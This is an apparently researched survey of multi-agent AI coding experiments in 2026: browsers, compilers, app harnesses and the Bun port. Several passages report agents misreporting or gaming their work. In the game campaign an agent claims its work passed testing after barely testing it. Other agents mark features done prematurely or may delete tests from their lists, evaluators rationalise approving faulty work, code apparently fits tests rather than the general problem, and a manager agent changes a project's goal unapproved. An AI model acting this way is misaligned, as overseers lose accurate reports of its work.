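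Cursor didn't claim that the browser was ready for use. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle said that he wouldn't replace Chrome with it, but that it was better than anything earlier models could have built. By July, Lin had also written that the browser fell far short of polished software.

It was also unclear whether the job had needed thousands of agents. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that embedding-shapes then built a small browser in three days with a single agent. It had 20,000 lines of code, displayed HTML and CSS, and used no outside Rust packages, though it relied on the operating system for images and text. The project was supervised and had a narrower aim, so it isn't directly comparable, but it weakened the case for large teams. Willison told Imustaskforhelp on Hacker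 News that he was still waiting for a convincing example of such a team.

### Later runs with measurable results

Cursor next tried the system on problems where a program could score the result. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, April 2026) reported three weeks of unattended work on 235 kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The agents beat the baseline, code that a single agent had already optimised, on 149 kernels, and their versions were 38% faster on average across all 235. The benchmark rejected any speed beyond what the chip could physically reach, which guarded against some forms of reward hacking. In May a rival's announcement, *WarpSpeed Just Beat Cursor* (2026), reported beating the benchmark's baselines on 90% of the same problems after one day, so Cursor's three-week run doesn't show that the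 task needed that long.

In July, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared the earlier system with a redesigned one by having each rebuild the database program SQLite in Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Lin graded the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers were known, and didn't tell the agents about this test. After four hours, the new system answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and the old one 11% to 77%. All four versions of the new system later reached 100%.

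The difference was clearest when the model Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the coding:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 before Lin stopped the run | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |
| Queries correct after four hours | Stopped before two hours | 80% |

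The old system made about 70 times as many commits and had to be stopped, so the browser's 1,000 commits an hour are poor evidence of progress. The other measures also cast doubt on some of Lin's conclusions from January, when Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. By July Lin had found that workers usually overwrote the other agent's change or gave up their own, and had assigned a neutral agent to settle conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, this agent acts only when two changes collide, so other work doesn't have to wait for it.

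Other changes dealt with faults that are hard for a compiler to detect. Planners had been solving the same problem in different ways without knowing it, so they are now instructed to make design decisions themselves and never to leave the same question to two subplanners. Other planners knew about each other but kept reversing each other's changes to the same files, so agents now record decisions in shared documents that the code refers to. Review agents check the work using different models and different amounts of information. When a file grows too large, the system blocks further commits to it until another agent splits it up. Agents may change core code outside their own task if they leave a comment explaining why.

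With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every query, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Lin reported one run for each combination of system and models, so the results don't show how often either system would succeed. The new system still depended on the model. Lin wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out because its runs went out of control and there was no time to adjust the instructions. The completed runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565.

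Cursor has since made the approach part of its product. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* describes a research preview, offered to customers in February, in which agents propose a plan before starting work. In September, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* announced a version in which one coordinator can give tasks to thousands of agents over several months.

Other developers have continued to build browsers with AI. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, November 2026) describes one that Claude had been writing from scratch for seven weeks, in an experiment on how a fully autonomous system behaves on a large project. The browser could already display a post on X, a site that relies heavily on JavaScript.

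## Anthropic's C compiler: sixteen agents without a coordinator

Around the time Cursor was putting planners in charge of its agents, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a team with no planner. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working for two weeks on a compiler for the programming language C. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and each one chose its own tasks.

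A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. An assembler turns those instructions into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. Carlini asked the agents to write a compiler from scratch in Rust that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. Carlini specified some of the design but left the details to them. The task suits unattended work because a simple program can check much of the result by compiling a test program, running it and comparing the output with the known answer.

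### The restart loop

Each agent ran in a version of the Ralph loop, which restarted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same prompt whenever a session ended. The agent's instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, choose the next piece and keep going until the compiler was perfect. If an agent declared success too early, only its own session ended, and the loop started another. The loop broke once, when an agent accidentally killed every running copy of the shell, including the one that restarted it.

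The loop comes from Geoff Huntley, a software developer who named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls a demonstration in June 2025 and dates the published description to July. In that description, *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley reduces the method to one line of code that feeds the same prompt to an agent forever. The agent does only one task per session, because its work gets worse as the context window fills.

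Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED, and supervised it closely. He often threw away the agent's to-do list and had it write a new one, and he warned readers that they would sometimes wake up to code that didn't compile. It took him a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways. Dex used a six-hour run to tidy up a company's front-end code. The feedback was mostly positive, but the changes soon conflicted with other changes to the code, and the team never merged them. Dex's team now lets such loops make one small change a night.

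Huntley also advised against teams of agents that communicate with each other, because each agent is already unpredictable on its own. Carlini's agents shared little more than a repository.

### Claiming tasks through git

Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. To claim a task, it added a text file such as parse_if_statement.txt to a folder called current_tasks and pushed the file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git accepted the first push and rejected the second, because the second agent's copy was out of date. The second agent then fetched the latest version, saw that the task was taken, and had to pick another.

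When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent. Carlini considered Claude capable of resolving them but does not report how many changes were lost. Lin had assumed the same at Cursor and later had to give up that assumption.

The claims worked better than Cursor's early locks on a single shared file. Each task had its own file, so agents didn't have to wait for one another, and an abandoned claim would block one task instead of the whole team.

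Without a coordinator, agents mostly took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Cursor's agents had avoided hard problems when they had no leader. The compiler's tests probably helped prevent this, since a test keeps failing until an agent fixes the cause. To pass on what they had learned, the agents kept progress files and, when stuck on a bug, a list of failed approaches. Carlini also set part of the division of labour by giving some agents permanent jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design from the viewpoint of an experienced Rust developer.

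### Tests in place of a supervisor

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs, watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. No person took part in the individual sessions, but Carlini kept changing the agents' environment during the two weeks, so the project as a whole was not strictly unattended.

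Some changes dealt with the model's weaknesses. Long test output would have filled the context window, so the harness printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Claude also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each agent, which let it recognise regressions. If the samples were independent, sixteen samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests.

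Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration and stricter rules against commits that broke existing code.

### How GCC split the kernel into separate problems

While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

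Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a trusted reference. The kernel consists of thousands of C files, which are compiled separately and then linked together. Some can be compiled with one compiler and the rest with another, provided both compilers follow the same conventions. The new harness compiled a random selection of the files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the test had found no bug in how Claude's compiler handled the selected files. If it failed, the fault was somewhere in those files, and the agent could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC and testing again.

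An example with an invented number of errors shows why this restored parallel work. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) counted 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of the kernel. Suppose that Claude's compiler translates 20 of them wrongly. If all sixteen agents compile the whole kernel with it, they all run into the same first failure. If each agent uses it on a different random 5% of the files, or about 142, each agent has a 64% chance of getting at least one faulty file. Two agents that each get exactly one faulty file have a one in twenty chance of getting the same one. An agent can find a single faulty file in seven or eight more builds by repeatedly halving its selection.

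The agents could assume that the files GCC compiled were good, so any failure had to come from the others, and the agents didn't need to know what the correct translation looked like. The method was weaker against faults that appeared only when Claude's compiler had translated both files of a pair, because a random 5% of the files includes any given pair only about once in 400 draws. Carlini therefore also used delta debugging, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing set and checks whether the failure remains.

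The method needs a trusted program that already does the same job, and a project made of parts that can be swapped one at a time. Most new software has neither, but a rewrite of existing software at least has the old version. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes one such rewrite. Claude wrote the first version of the core code in about a week, and teams of agents then used the existing Python version to find and fix differences in the new one.

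### What two weeks produced

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture test", and also compiled several large open-source programs and the game Doom.

The compiler still depended on GCC in places. A PC with an x86 processor starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler called GCC instead. The compiler's own assembler and linker were still buggy, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiled programs ran more slowly than GCC's with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and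 repairs kept breaking existing functions.

The project's documentation, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, describes a later version of the compiler, which uses its own assembler and linker by default and has built more than 150 additional projects. Claude also wrote this documentation, except for one paragraph in which a person advises against using the code, says that none of it has been validated for correctness and warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

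Outside users quickly found problems. The documentation's "Hello world" example failed on fresh installations of two common Linux versions because the compiler couldn't find some standard files. In harshanu.space's test, three days after the announcement, the compiler translated all 2,844 kernel files without errors, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. This doesn't refute Carlini's result, because the test seems to have used Claude's assembler for these files, whereas Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.

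SQLite compiled with Anthropic's compiler gave correct answers in the same test, but it took 2 hours and 6 minutes to finish a benchmark that GCC's unoptimised version finished in 10.3 seconds. One of the 42 operations took 98% of that time, so the overall ratio of 737 is misleading. Without that operation, the slowdown is between 10 and 20 times. The explanation on harshanu.space is that inefficient code, perhaps ten times slower per step, ran about a billion times. But that would make the operation only ten times slower in total, and it was 158,000 times slower. GCC's version finished the operation in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion steps, so the two versions probably searched the data in different ways. If a compiler bug caused the difference, checking SQLite's answers could not reveal it.

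### Existing compilers and hidden bugs

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, studied the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) judged the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", similar to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. Its first major commit already contained the basic architecture. Lattner found nothing novel in the design and wrote that Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. The agents had no internet access, but the model had learned from both compilers in training. Lattner did not criticize the compiler for this, because he had learned from GCC while building Clang, but he thought it raised difficult questions about copyright.

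The project is therefore good evidence that agents can assemble a large system from known techniques, but weak evidence about software with no existing examples to follow, or about how agents compare with the people who developed GCC. Some commentators compare the project's two weeks with GCC's 37 years. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes the reply of Steve Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, that GCC fully worked for the C language of 1987. GCC's developers spent the later decades keeping up with new languages, processors and optimisation methods.

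It is harder to tell how much Carlini's instructions contributed. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) calculated that if each of the compiler's 351 files had a 99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 2.9% of the time, and guessed that people had given the model detailed specifications of how the parts fit together. Carlini described much looser instructions but had not released the prompts. The calculation also leaves out repairs, which the agents could make during two weeks of testing.

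Lattner's main criticism was that the agents seemed to have written code to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, so he expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite. *An LLM generated C compiler*, a post to the SystemSafety mailing list, is consistent with this. It reports that the compiler handled correct C well but was very poor at detecting errors in incorrect C, and that at least one of its optimisations had no effect. Carlini's agents practised on working software, such as the kernel and SQLite, so they had little reason to get error detection right.

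John Regehr put the compiler through a much harder test with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his research group that generate random C programs to find compiler bugs. They reveal miscompilation, in which a compiler silently produces a program that behaves wrongly. *Claude C Compiler* (Regehr, 2026) cites a first trial by other users in which the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr then reduced each failure he found to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to repair. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no further miscompilation, so the remaining failure rate on such programs is very likely below 2 in 100,000.

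The bugs were basic. One could make the compiler treat the negative of a 32-bit unsigned 8 as −8 instead of the 4,294,967,288 that C requires. Regehr thought that a serious compiler would not contain such mistakes, yet neither the test suites nor the kernel had exposed them. But 11 repairs would not have been enough if the whole design had fitted only the original tests, so Lattner's prediction was partly too pessimistic. The tests may partly explain the limit Carlini ran into, although repairing small bugs is easier than adding features. Regehr expected more bugs in the parts of C that his tools don't generate, and wrote that people who work on production compilers would not find this one useful even as a prototype.

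### The same task with other models

Carlini had given this task to every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6's compiler could compile the kernel. The results clearly improved, but Carlini doesn't report the budgets or the number of attempts for the earlier models, and a better harness may explain some of the improvement.

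The closest later repeat of Carlini's experiment is *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They had DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, write a C compiler in Rust from an empty repository. Unlike Carlini, they used a hierarchy, in which manager agents divided and reviewed the work and executor agents wrote the code.

| | Carlini | Huang and colleagues |
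|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 | 1,019 |
| Duration | Two weeks | 123 hours |
| Model cost | Just under $20,000 | $44 |
| Lines of Rust | About 100,000 | 219,676 |
| Linux kernel | Built for three processor families | Not attempted |
| Csmith programs miscompiled | 14 of 101 before Regehr's repairs | 6 of 100 at first, none after repairs |

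The cost fell by a factor of about 450, but the second task was easier. The compiler targeted only x86 processors, and its agents didn't have to get it to compile the kernel, the task that had stalled Carlini's team. Repairs raised the number of random programs that passed from 61 to 93 out of 100, and all 93 still passed after a later revision. The other seven also timed out with Clang.

Huang and colleagues also had DeepSeek continue work on a second compiler that another model had started. They report that the compiler passed all 1,820 LLVM tests on its list, which had begun with 1,870. Some entries were removed during the run because they were not proper tests or were meant for other processors, and others because they used features that the compiler didn't support. Because the list changed during the run, the perfect score is weaker evidence than the 93 passes on a fixed set.

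*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a more demanding project in which people stayed involved. Parallel agents took six weeks to port CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, to the language Lean. At one point an agent recommended local repairs to the register allocator, the part that decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. The person in charge proposed following CompCert's approach instead, and an agent later reported that the new allocator passed all 139 applicable tests. The record doesn't show whether the local repairs would have worked as well. In Claude's compiler, the register allocator was the main reason compiled programs ran slowly, according to harshanu.space.

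## Applications from a short brief: planner, builder and tester

Carlini's agents had thousands of tests to pass and a trusted compiler to compare theirs with. Someone who asks for a new application in two or three sentences usually has neither. The agents have to decide what the application should do, build it, and write checks to find out whether it works. Anthropic published two harnesses for such projects, in November 2025 and March 2026, and the software company Factory and a university group have published systems with similar roles.

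### A feature list for agents with no memory

In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), engineers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a clone of the chat site claude.ai and ran it in a loop over many context windows. At first, the agent tried to build everything at once and filled its context window halfway through a feature. The next session found half-written code without notes and spent much of its time guessing what the previous one had been doing. Compaction didn't prevent this. Later in the project, a new session would see that a lot already worked and declare the job done.

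The remedy was a special prompt for the first session, which tells the agent to write a script that starts the application, a progress file for later sessions and a list of every feature the finished product needs. The clone's list had more than 200 entries. One requires the "New chat" button to open a fresh conversation and gives five steps to check it. Every entry starts marked as failing, so the agent in a later session can see how much is missing.

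Each later session reads the progress file and the commit history, starts the application and tests something basic, such as sending a chat message and waiting for the reply. If that works, the session takes on one failing feature, as in a round of the Ralph loop. The first agent and the later ones use the same model and tools, and differ only in their opening prompts.

An agent could also complete such a list by deleting entries. The prompt therefore allowed agents to change only whether a test was marked as passing, and told them that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text file. Both measures depend on the agent following instructions, so a list that the agent couldn't edit would be safer.

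Agents still marked features as passing too early. They ran small tests or sent a request to the server, and didn't notice that the feature failed for users. They did much better once they had a tool for operating a web browser and taking screenshots. But the tool couldn't show them the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used those boxes had more bugs. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) points out that Anthropic gave no completion rates, bug rates or costs. Anthropic's article is therefore good evidence of how such runs fail, but weak evidence of how often the remedy works.

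### A tester that uses the application

In that harness, the agent that wrote a feature also decided whether it passed. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, divided the job among three agents:

- The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. It leaves the technical details open, because a wrong detail in the plan would spread into everything built on it.
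- The builder implements one feature at a time.
- The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and checks the server and the database. It grades the product's depth, function, appearance and code. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the builder gets the work back with a list of faults.

Before writing any code for a feature, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree. This makes a vague item in the plan testable. In the first trial, the agreement for the level editor had 27 criteria.

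In that trial, Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the full harness the same one-sentence request for a program that makes simple video games. Both used Opus 4.5. The single agent finished in 20 minutes for $9. Its program looked about right, but when Rajasekaran started a game, the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness took six hours and cost $200. Its planner expanded the request into 16 features, and the game was playable, although the character sank into a platform and couldn't get past a wall that was too high to jump over.

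The evaluator reported a fill tool that painted only the two ends of a dragged rectangle. It also reported a delete key that did nothing, because the code required two things to be selected and a click selected only one.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The harness ran for 18 times as long as the single agent, cost 22 times as much and followed a more ambitious plan, and Rajasekaran reports one run of each. A fairer comparison would have given a single agent the same plan and a $200 budget.

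The evaluator also needed a lot of human preparation. Early versions tested superficially, and when they found real faults, they produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran read the logs several times, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting the instructions each time. Tuning the evaluator was still much easier than making a builder critical of its own code. The finished evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

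### What newer models made unnecessary

Each part of a harness is there because its designer assumes the model can't do something alone, and Rajasekaran tested those assumptions as new models came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, so an earlier harness regularly cleared the window and started a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts and relied on compaction.

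With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed to work feature by feature, and the evaluator could wait until the end of a build. Rajasekaran first tried cutting most of the harness at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the builder started coding immediately and produced a smaller application. The evaluator was now a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably, but it still helped with harder ones.

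The test of the simpler harness was a music production program that runs in a browser:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

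The evaluations made up only 8% of the cost, but they led to another $43 of building. After the first build, the program looked impressive, yet users couldn't drag a recording along the timeline and the instruments had no controls. After the second, the record button switched on and off without recording anything. ChatDev had produced similarly unfinished code in 2023, but here a tester reported it in time to fix it. Rajasekaran made a short song with the final version but considered the program far from professional software. There was no single-agent run for comparison.

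Anthropic has since added a separate evaluator to Claude Code. A user can set a goal, and the evaluator checks whether it has been met each time the agent finishes a turn. A user can also set up a script that keeps the agent working until a test passes, but according to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code overrides the script after it has stopped the agent from finishing eight times in a row.

### Fixing the criteria before writing the code

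Agents that write their own tests often write them after the code, and such tests tend to confirm whatever the code does. Suppose a shop wants free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but the agent's code gives it only on orders above $50. If the agent bases a test on that code, the test may check that a $50 order is charged for shipping. This test passes, but it will fail if anyone later corrects the code. A test based on the shop's request would have exposed the mistake.

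Factory built its product Missions around this problem. Luan (2026), in *How Missions Work*, argues that the problem affects plans as well as code, because an agent that has already planned the features will choose success criteria that suit them. In Missions, a coordinating agent first questions the user until the requirements are clear. It then lists the behaviours that the finished product must show and the evidence needed for each. In one example, a guest sees "Sign in for pricing" in a catalogue and real prices after logging in, with a screenshot of each view as proof. The coordinator plans the features only after writing this list, and each feature has to name the behaviours it will deliver.

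Workers also write their tests before their code. When a group of features is finished, some fresh agents review the code and others use the application without looking at the code. These validators report faults to the coordinator instead of repairing them, and the coordinator creates new tasks for workers.

This order prevents the code from influencing the criteria, but it doesn't prevent misunderstandings. If the coordinator reads "$50 or more" as "more than $50", the criteria, the tests and the code will all use the wrong rule. The main protection is the questions at the start, which require the user's attention before the unattended part begins.

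Luan's example is a clone of Slack that took 16.5 hours to build, with validation accounting for 37% of that time. None of the six milestones passed on the first attempt; one passed on the second, one on the third and four on the fourth. The validators reported 81 issues and classed 65 of them as blocking, which led to 21 repair tasks on top of the 40 planned features. The workers had tested every feature and judged it finished, so without separate validation the user would probably have received a badly flawed product.

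These are a vendor's figures for a run it chose to publish. Luan doesn't say how many of the 81 reports were right, or what faults a person found in the finished clone. The tests executed 89% of the program's statements, but a test can execute a statement without checking that its result is correct.

Factory's launch announcement, *Introducing Missions*, is even less informative about reliability, because it doesn't give the share of missions that succeeded. It carries a 2025 date but names models released in 2026. Factory reports that the median mission ran for about two hours and that 14% ran for more than a day. The longest lasted 16 days according to the text and 14 according to a chart. Many of these runs were probably not unattended, since the announcement tells users to monitor progress and help workers that get stuck. Factory acknowledges that errors accumulate in long plans and that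 workers get stuck on problems a person would handle easily. It also found that running tasks mostly one after another worked better than running many in parallel.

### TheBotCompany: managers that hire and dismiss workers

The university group published more complete results, including the rejections and failures. In *TheBotCompany*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a brief of 20 to 80 words on what to build and how to judge success, then let them work without further human instructions until they declared the project finished.

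Three managers are permanent. Athena chooses the next milestone and sets a budget for it, measured in rounds of work. Ares assigns tasks to workers until the milestone seems complete. Apollo then checks the result and demands evidence, such as test output. If Apollo rejects the work, it goes back to Ares with half the budget. A milestone that started with eight rounds gets four for the first repair, then two, then one. After that it counts as failed, and Athena has to plan again. This limits how long the team can spend on a milestone it can't complete.

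Managers create workers by writing a file that specifies each worker's role, model, permitted tools and known pitfalls. They can edit the file as the project develops, or retire the worker. Apollo can have a worker check something without seeing the team's earlier discussion, so that other agents' arguments don't influence the verdict. Workers run one at a time, which avoids merge conflicts but slows the project.

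| Project | Goal | Milestones | Hours | Cost | Rejected by Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2Sim | Simulate Apple's M2 processor with an average timing error of at most 20% | 12 | 49.1 | $527 | 1 of 19 checks |
| GroundDB | A database that answers a standard set of queries correctly | 4 | 2.6 | $33 | 0 of 4 |
| RustLaTeX | A typesetting program for LaTeX documents with "binary identical" PDF output | 95 | 62.9 | $700 | 18 of 97 |
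| PyInterpreter | A Python interpreter written in C++ | 53 | 27.8 | $261 | 0 of 27 |

Lyu and colleagues report that all four projects reached their main goal, but RustLaTeX's goal had changed from the one in the brief. Athena concluded that identical files were impossible and switched to comparing the pages pixel by pixel with those of pdflatex, an established program. The final average similarity was 99.21%. The change was sensible, but nobody had approved it. A high score is also easier to reach than it sounds, because most of a page is white, so two pages can share nearly all their pixels while their text visibly differs.

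Most of Apollo's rejections on this project were of changes that made the pages less similar, but it didn't catch every such change. Milestone 92 altered the spacing of section headings and passed Apollo's tests, even though similarity on one document fell from 97.88% to 97.51%. Athena discovered the drop while planning the next milestone, had the change reversed and added it to a list of approaches known to fail. At milestone 95, Athena proposed almost the same change. This time Apollo measured the drop and rejected the change, and Athena ended the project. The list was supposed to prevent such repeats, but Athena had treated a slightly different version as a new idea.

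Apollo rejected no work on two of the projects. Both had exact tests that the builders could run themselves, so Lyu and colleagues concluded that Apollo had only to confirm finished work. That is plausible, but work that Apollo didn't reject could still have faults. In PyInterpreter, one of the two projects, a milestone broke something that an earlier one had completed.

Lyu and colleagues also compared TheBotCompany with a single Claude Code agent on the five hardest problems in ProjDevBench, a benchmark in which agents build whole programs and an online judge scores them. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. TheBotCompany averaged 53.2 points out of 80 and the single agent 43.6. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination, but all of it comes from one problem, on which TheBotCompany scored 48 and the single agent 0. Both averaged 54.5 on the other four. Each problem was run only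 once, so one lucky or unlucky attempt could have produced the difference.

TheBotCompany also used about 65% more output per submission. On a problem for which the single agent got full marks, TheBotCompany ran for nine days and scored 62.9. On another, it spent roughly 120 rounds on a bug it never fixed. The halving rule didn't prevent this because it limits repairs on each milestone, but not how many new milestones Athena can create for the same bug.

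### Looks, sound and play

It is easier for a tester to check that a button works than to judge whether a page is attractive. In a separate experiment on web design, Rajasekaran had the evaluator grade originality and overall design as well as function, because Claude's pages usually worked but looked bland. The evaluator learned from examples Rajasekaran had scored, so its grades reflected one person's taste. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

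A phrase about "museum quality" in the criteria also made the designs look more alike, so the grades partly rewarded a particular style. For an invented Dutch museum, the builder replaced a neat dark page in the tenth round with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors move through by way of doorways. Rajasekaran admired the change, but the scores don't measure whether the museum's visitors would prefer the ordinary page. In the music program, the evaluator could test the controls but not judge the song, because Claude can't hear.

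Games combine these difficulties. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, rjcorwin describes how he gave agents a plan for a four-part campaign in an existing game about seafaring cats, then went to bed. One agent used a Claude Opus model and another the newer Claude Fable 5. The Opus agent soon reported that its work had passed testing. A supervising agent found the speed suspicious, checked the records and discovered that the test had consisted of about 12 minutes of work and reading six files. The Fable agent needed 31 attempts to join its own game, then played it and reported real bugs.

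In the morning there was a playable suburb with three bosses, but cars drove sideways, characters got stuck inside buildings and the ship started on land. Once a person had pointed out such faults, the Fable agent could fix them and confirm the repairs with screenshots. The developer proposes having the game check automatically whether the ship is in the water and the cars are on the road. These checks would catch the same mistakes next time, provided somebody thinks of each rule beforehand. They would not measure whether the campaign was fun, and neither harness from Anthropic had a criterion for that. Rajasekaran's evaluator had approved a game maker whose level ended at a wall nobody could jump over, and a person found the problem after moving around briefly.

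## Porting Bun and the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust

A port rewrites an existing program in another programming language. Agents that port a program have an advantage over agents that build one from a short brief, because the old version defines what the new one should do. In 2026 the developers of Bun and of GitHub Copilot each used agents to produce about 800,000 lines of Rust this way, and both programs are now in everyday use. Bun's developers replaced all the old code at once, while GitHub replaced its code piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout.

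### Why Bun left Zig

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles source files, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the work, but it also promotes his employer's product.

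Many of Bun's bugs came from combining two ways of handling memory. The JavaScript engine frees memory automatically when a program no longer needs it, but Bun's own code had to free each piece explicitly. If the code failed to do so, memory leaked. If it freed a piece too early or twice, Bun could crash. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and Rust programs free memory automatically when a value goes out of scope. Rust also suited the method because agents repair errors reported by a compiler far more reliably than errors that produce no message.

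Sumner had planned to stay with Zig and enforce stricter coding rules. Complete rewrites have a bad reputation among programmers. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites Joel Spolsky's 2000 verdict that rewriting from scratch is the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it, with no time for bug fixes or new features. He set aside a week to test whether the new model could do it, though he didn't expect it to succeed.

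Sumner decided to port everything at once. A gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old parts with the new ones, and he thought from experience that this would be more painful. He also wanted a mechanical translation that kept the structure of the Zig code so that his team would still recognise it, and he left improvements for later. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions.

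### A porting guide and three trial files

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide for the other agents.

A second document, a table, set out rules for handling memory. Rust's compiler has to know how long each piece of memory stays valid and which part of the program must free it, and Zig code doesn't state this. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed a rule for each field. Two more agents looked for faults in each proposal, and the results went into the table. After another round of review to find contradictions between the guide and the table, Sumner read both himself. Dozens of agents could then make the same choices without communicating, whereas Cursor's planners had often solved the same problem in several different ways.

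Before starting on all 1,448 Zig files, Sumner tried the procedure on three. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version. Two reviewer agents compared its behaviour with the original and checked it against the guide and the table, and a fourth agent made the corrections. Sumner used the same four-agent arrangement for the rest of the port, first to translate files and later to fix compiler errors and failing tests.

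### How the reviewers worked

Rajasekaran's experiments had shown that agents tend to approve their own code. Sumner addressed this with adversarial review, in which no agent both writes and reviews code. The reviewing agents have their own context windows and must look for reasons why a change is wrong. They see the change but not the reasoning behind it, so a persuasive explanation can't sway them.

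One bug they caught was in code that closes a pipe, a channel through which Bun reads the output of another program. Bun hands the pipe to a library called libuv, which keeps the pipe's memory address, finishes closing it a moment later and then calls a function that frees the memory. But the new Rust code also freed that memory automatically at the end of the block, before libuv had finished. Libuv would have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe, and the function would then have freed it a second time. The fix stopped Rust from freeing the memory automatically.

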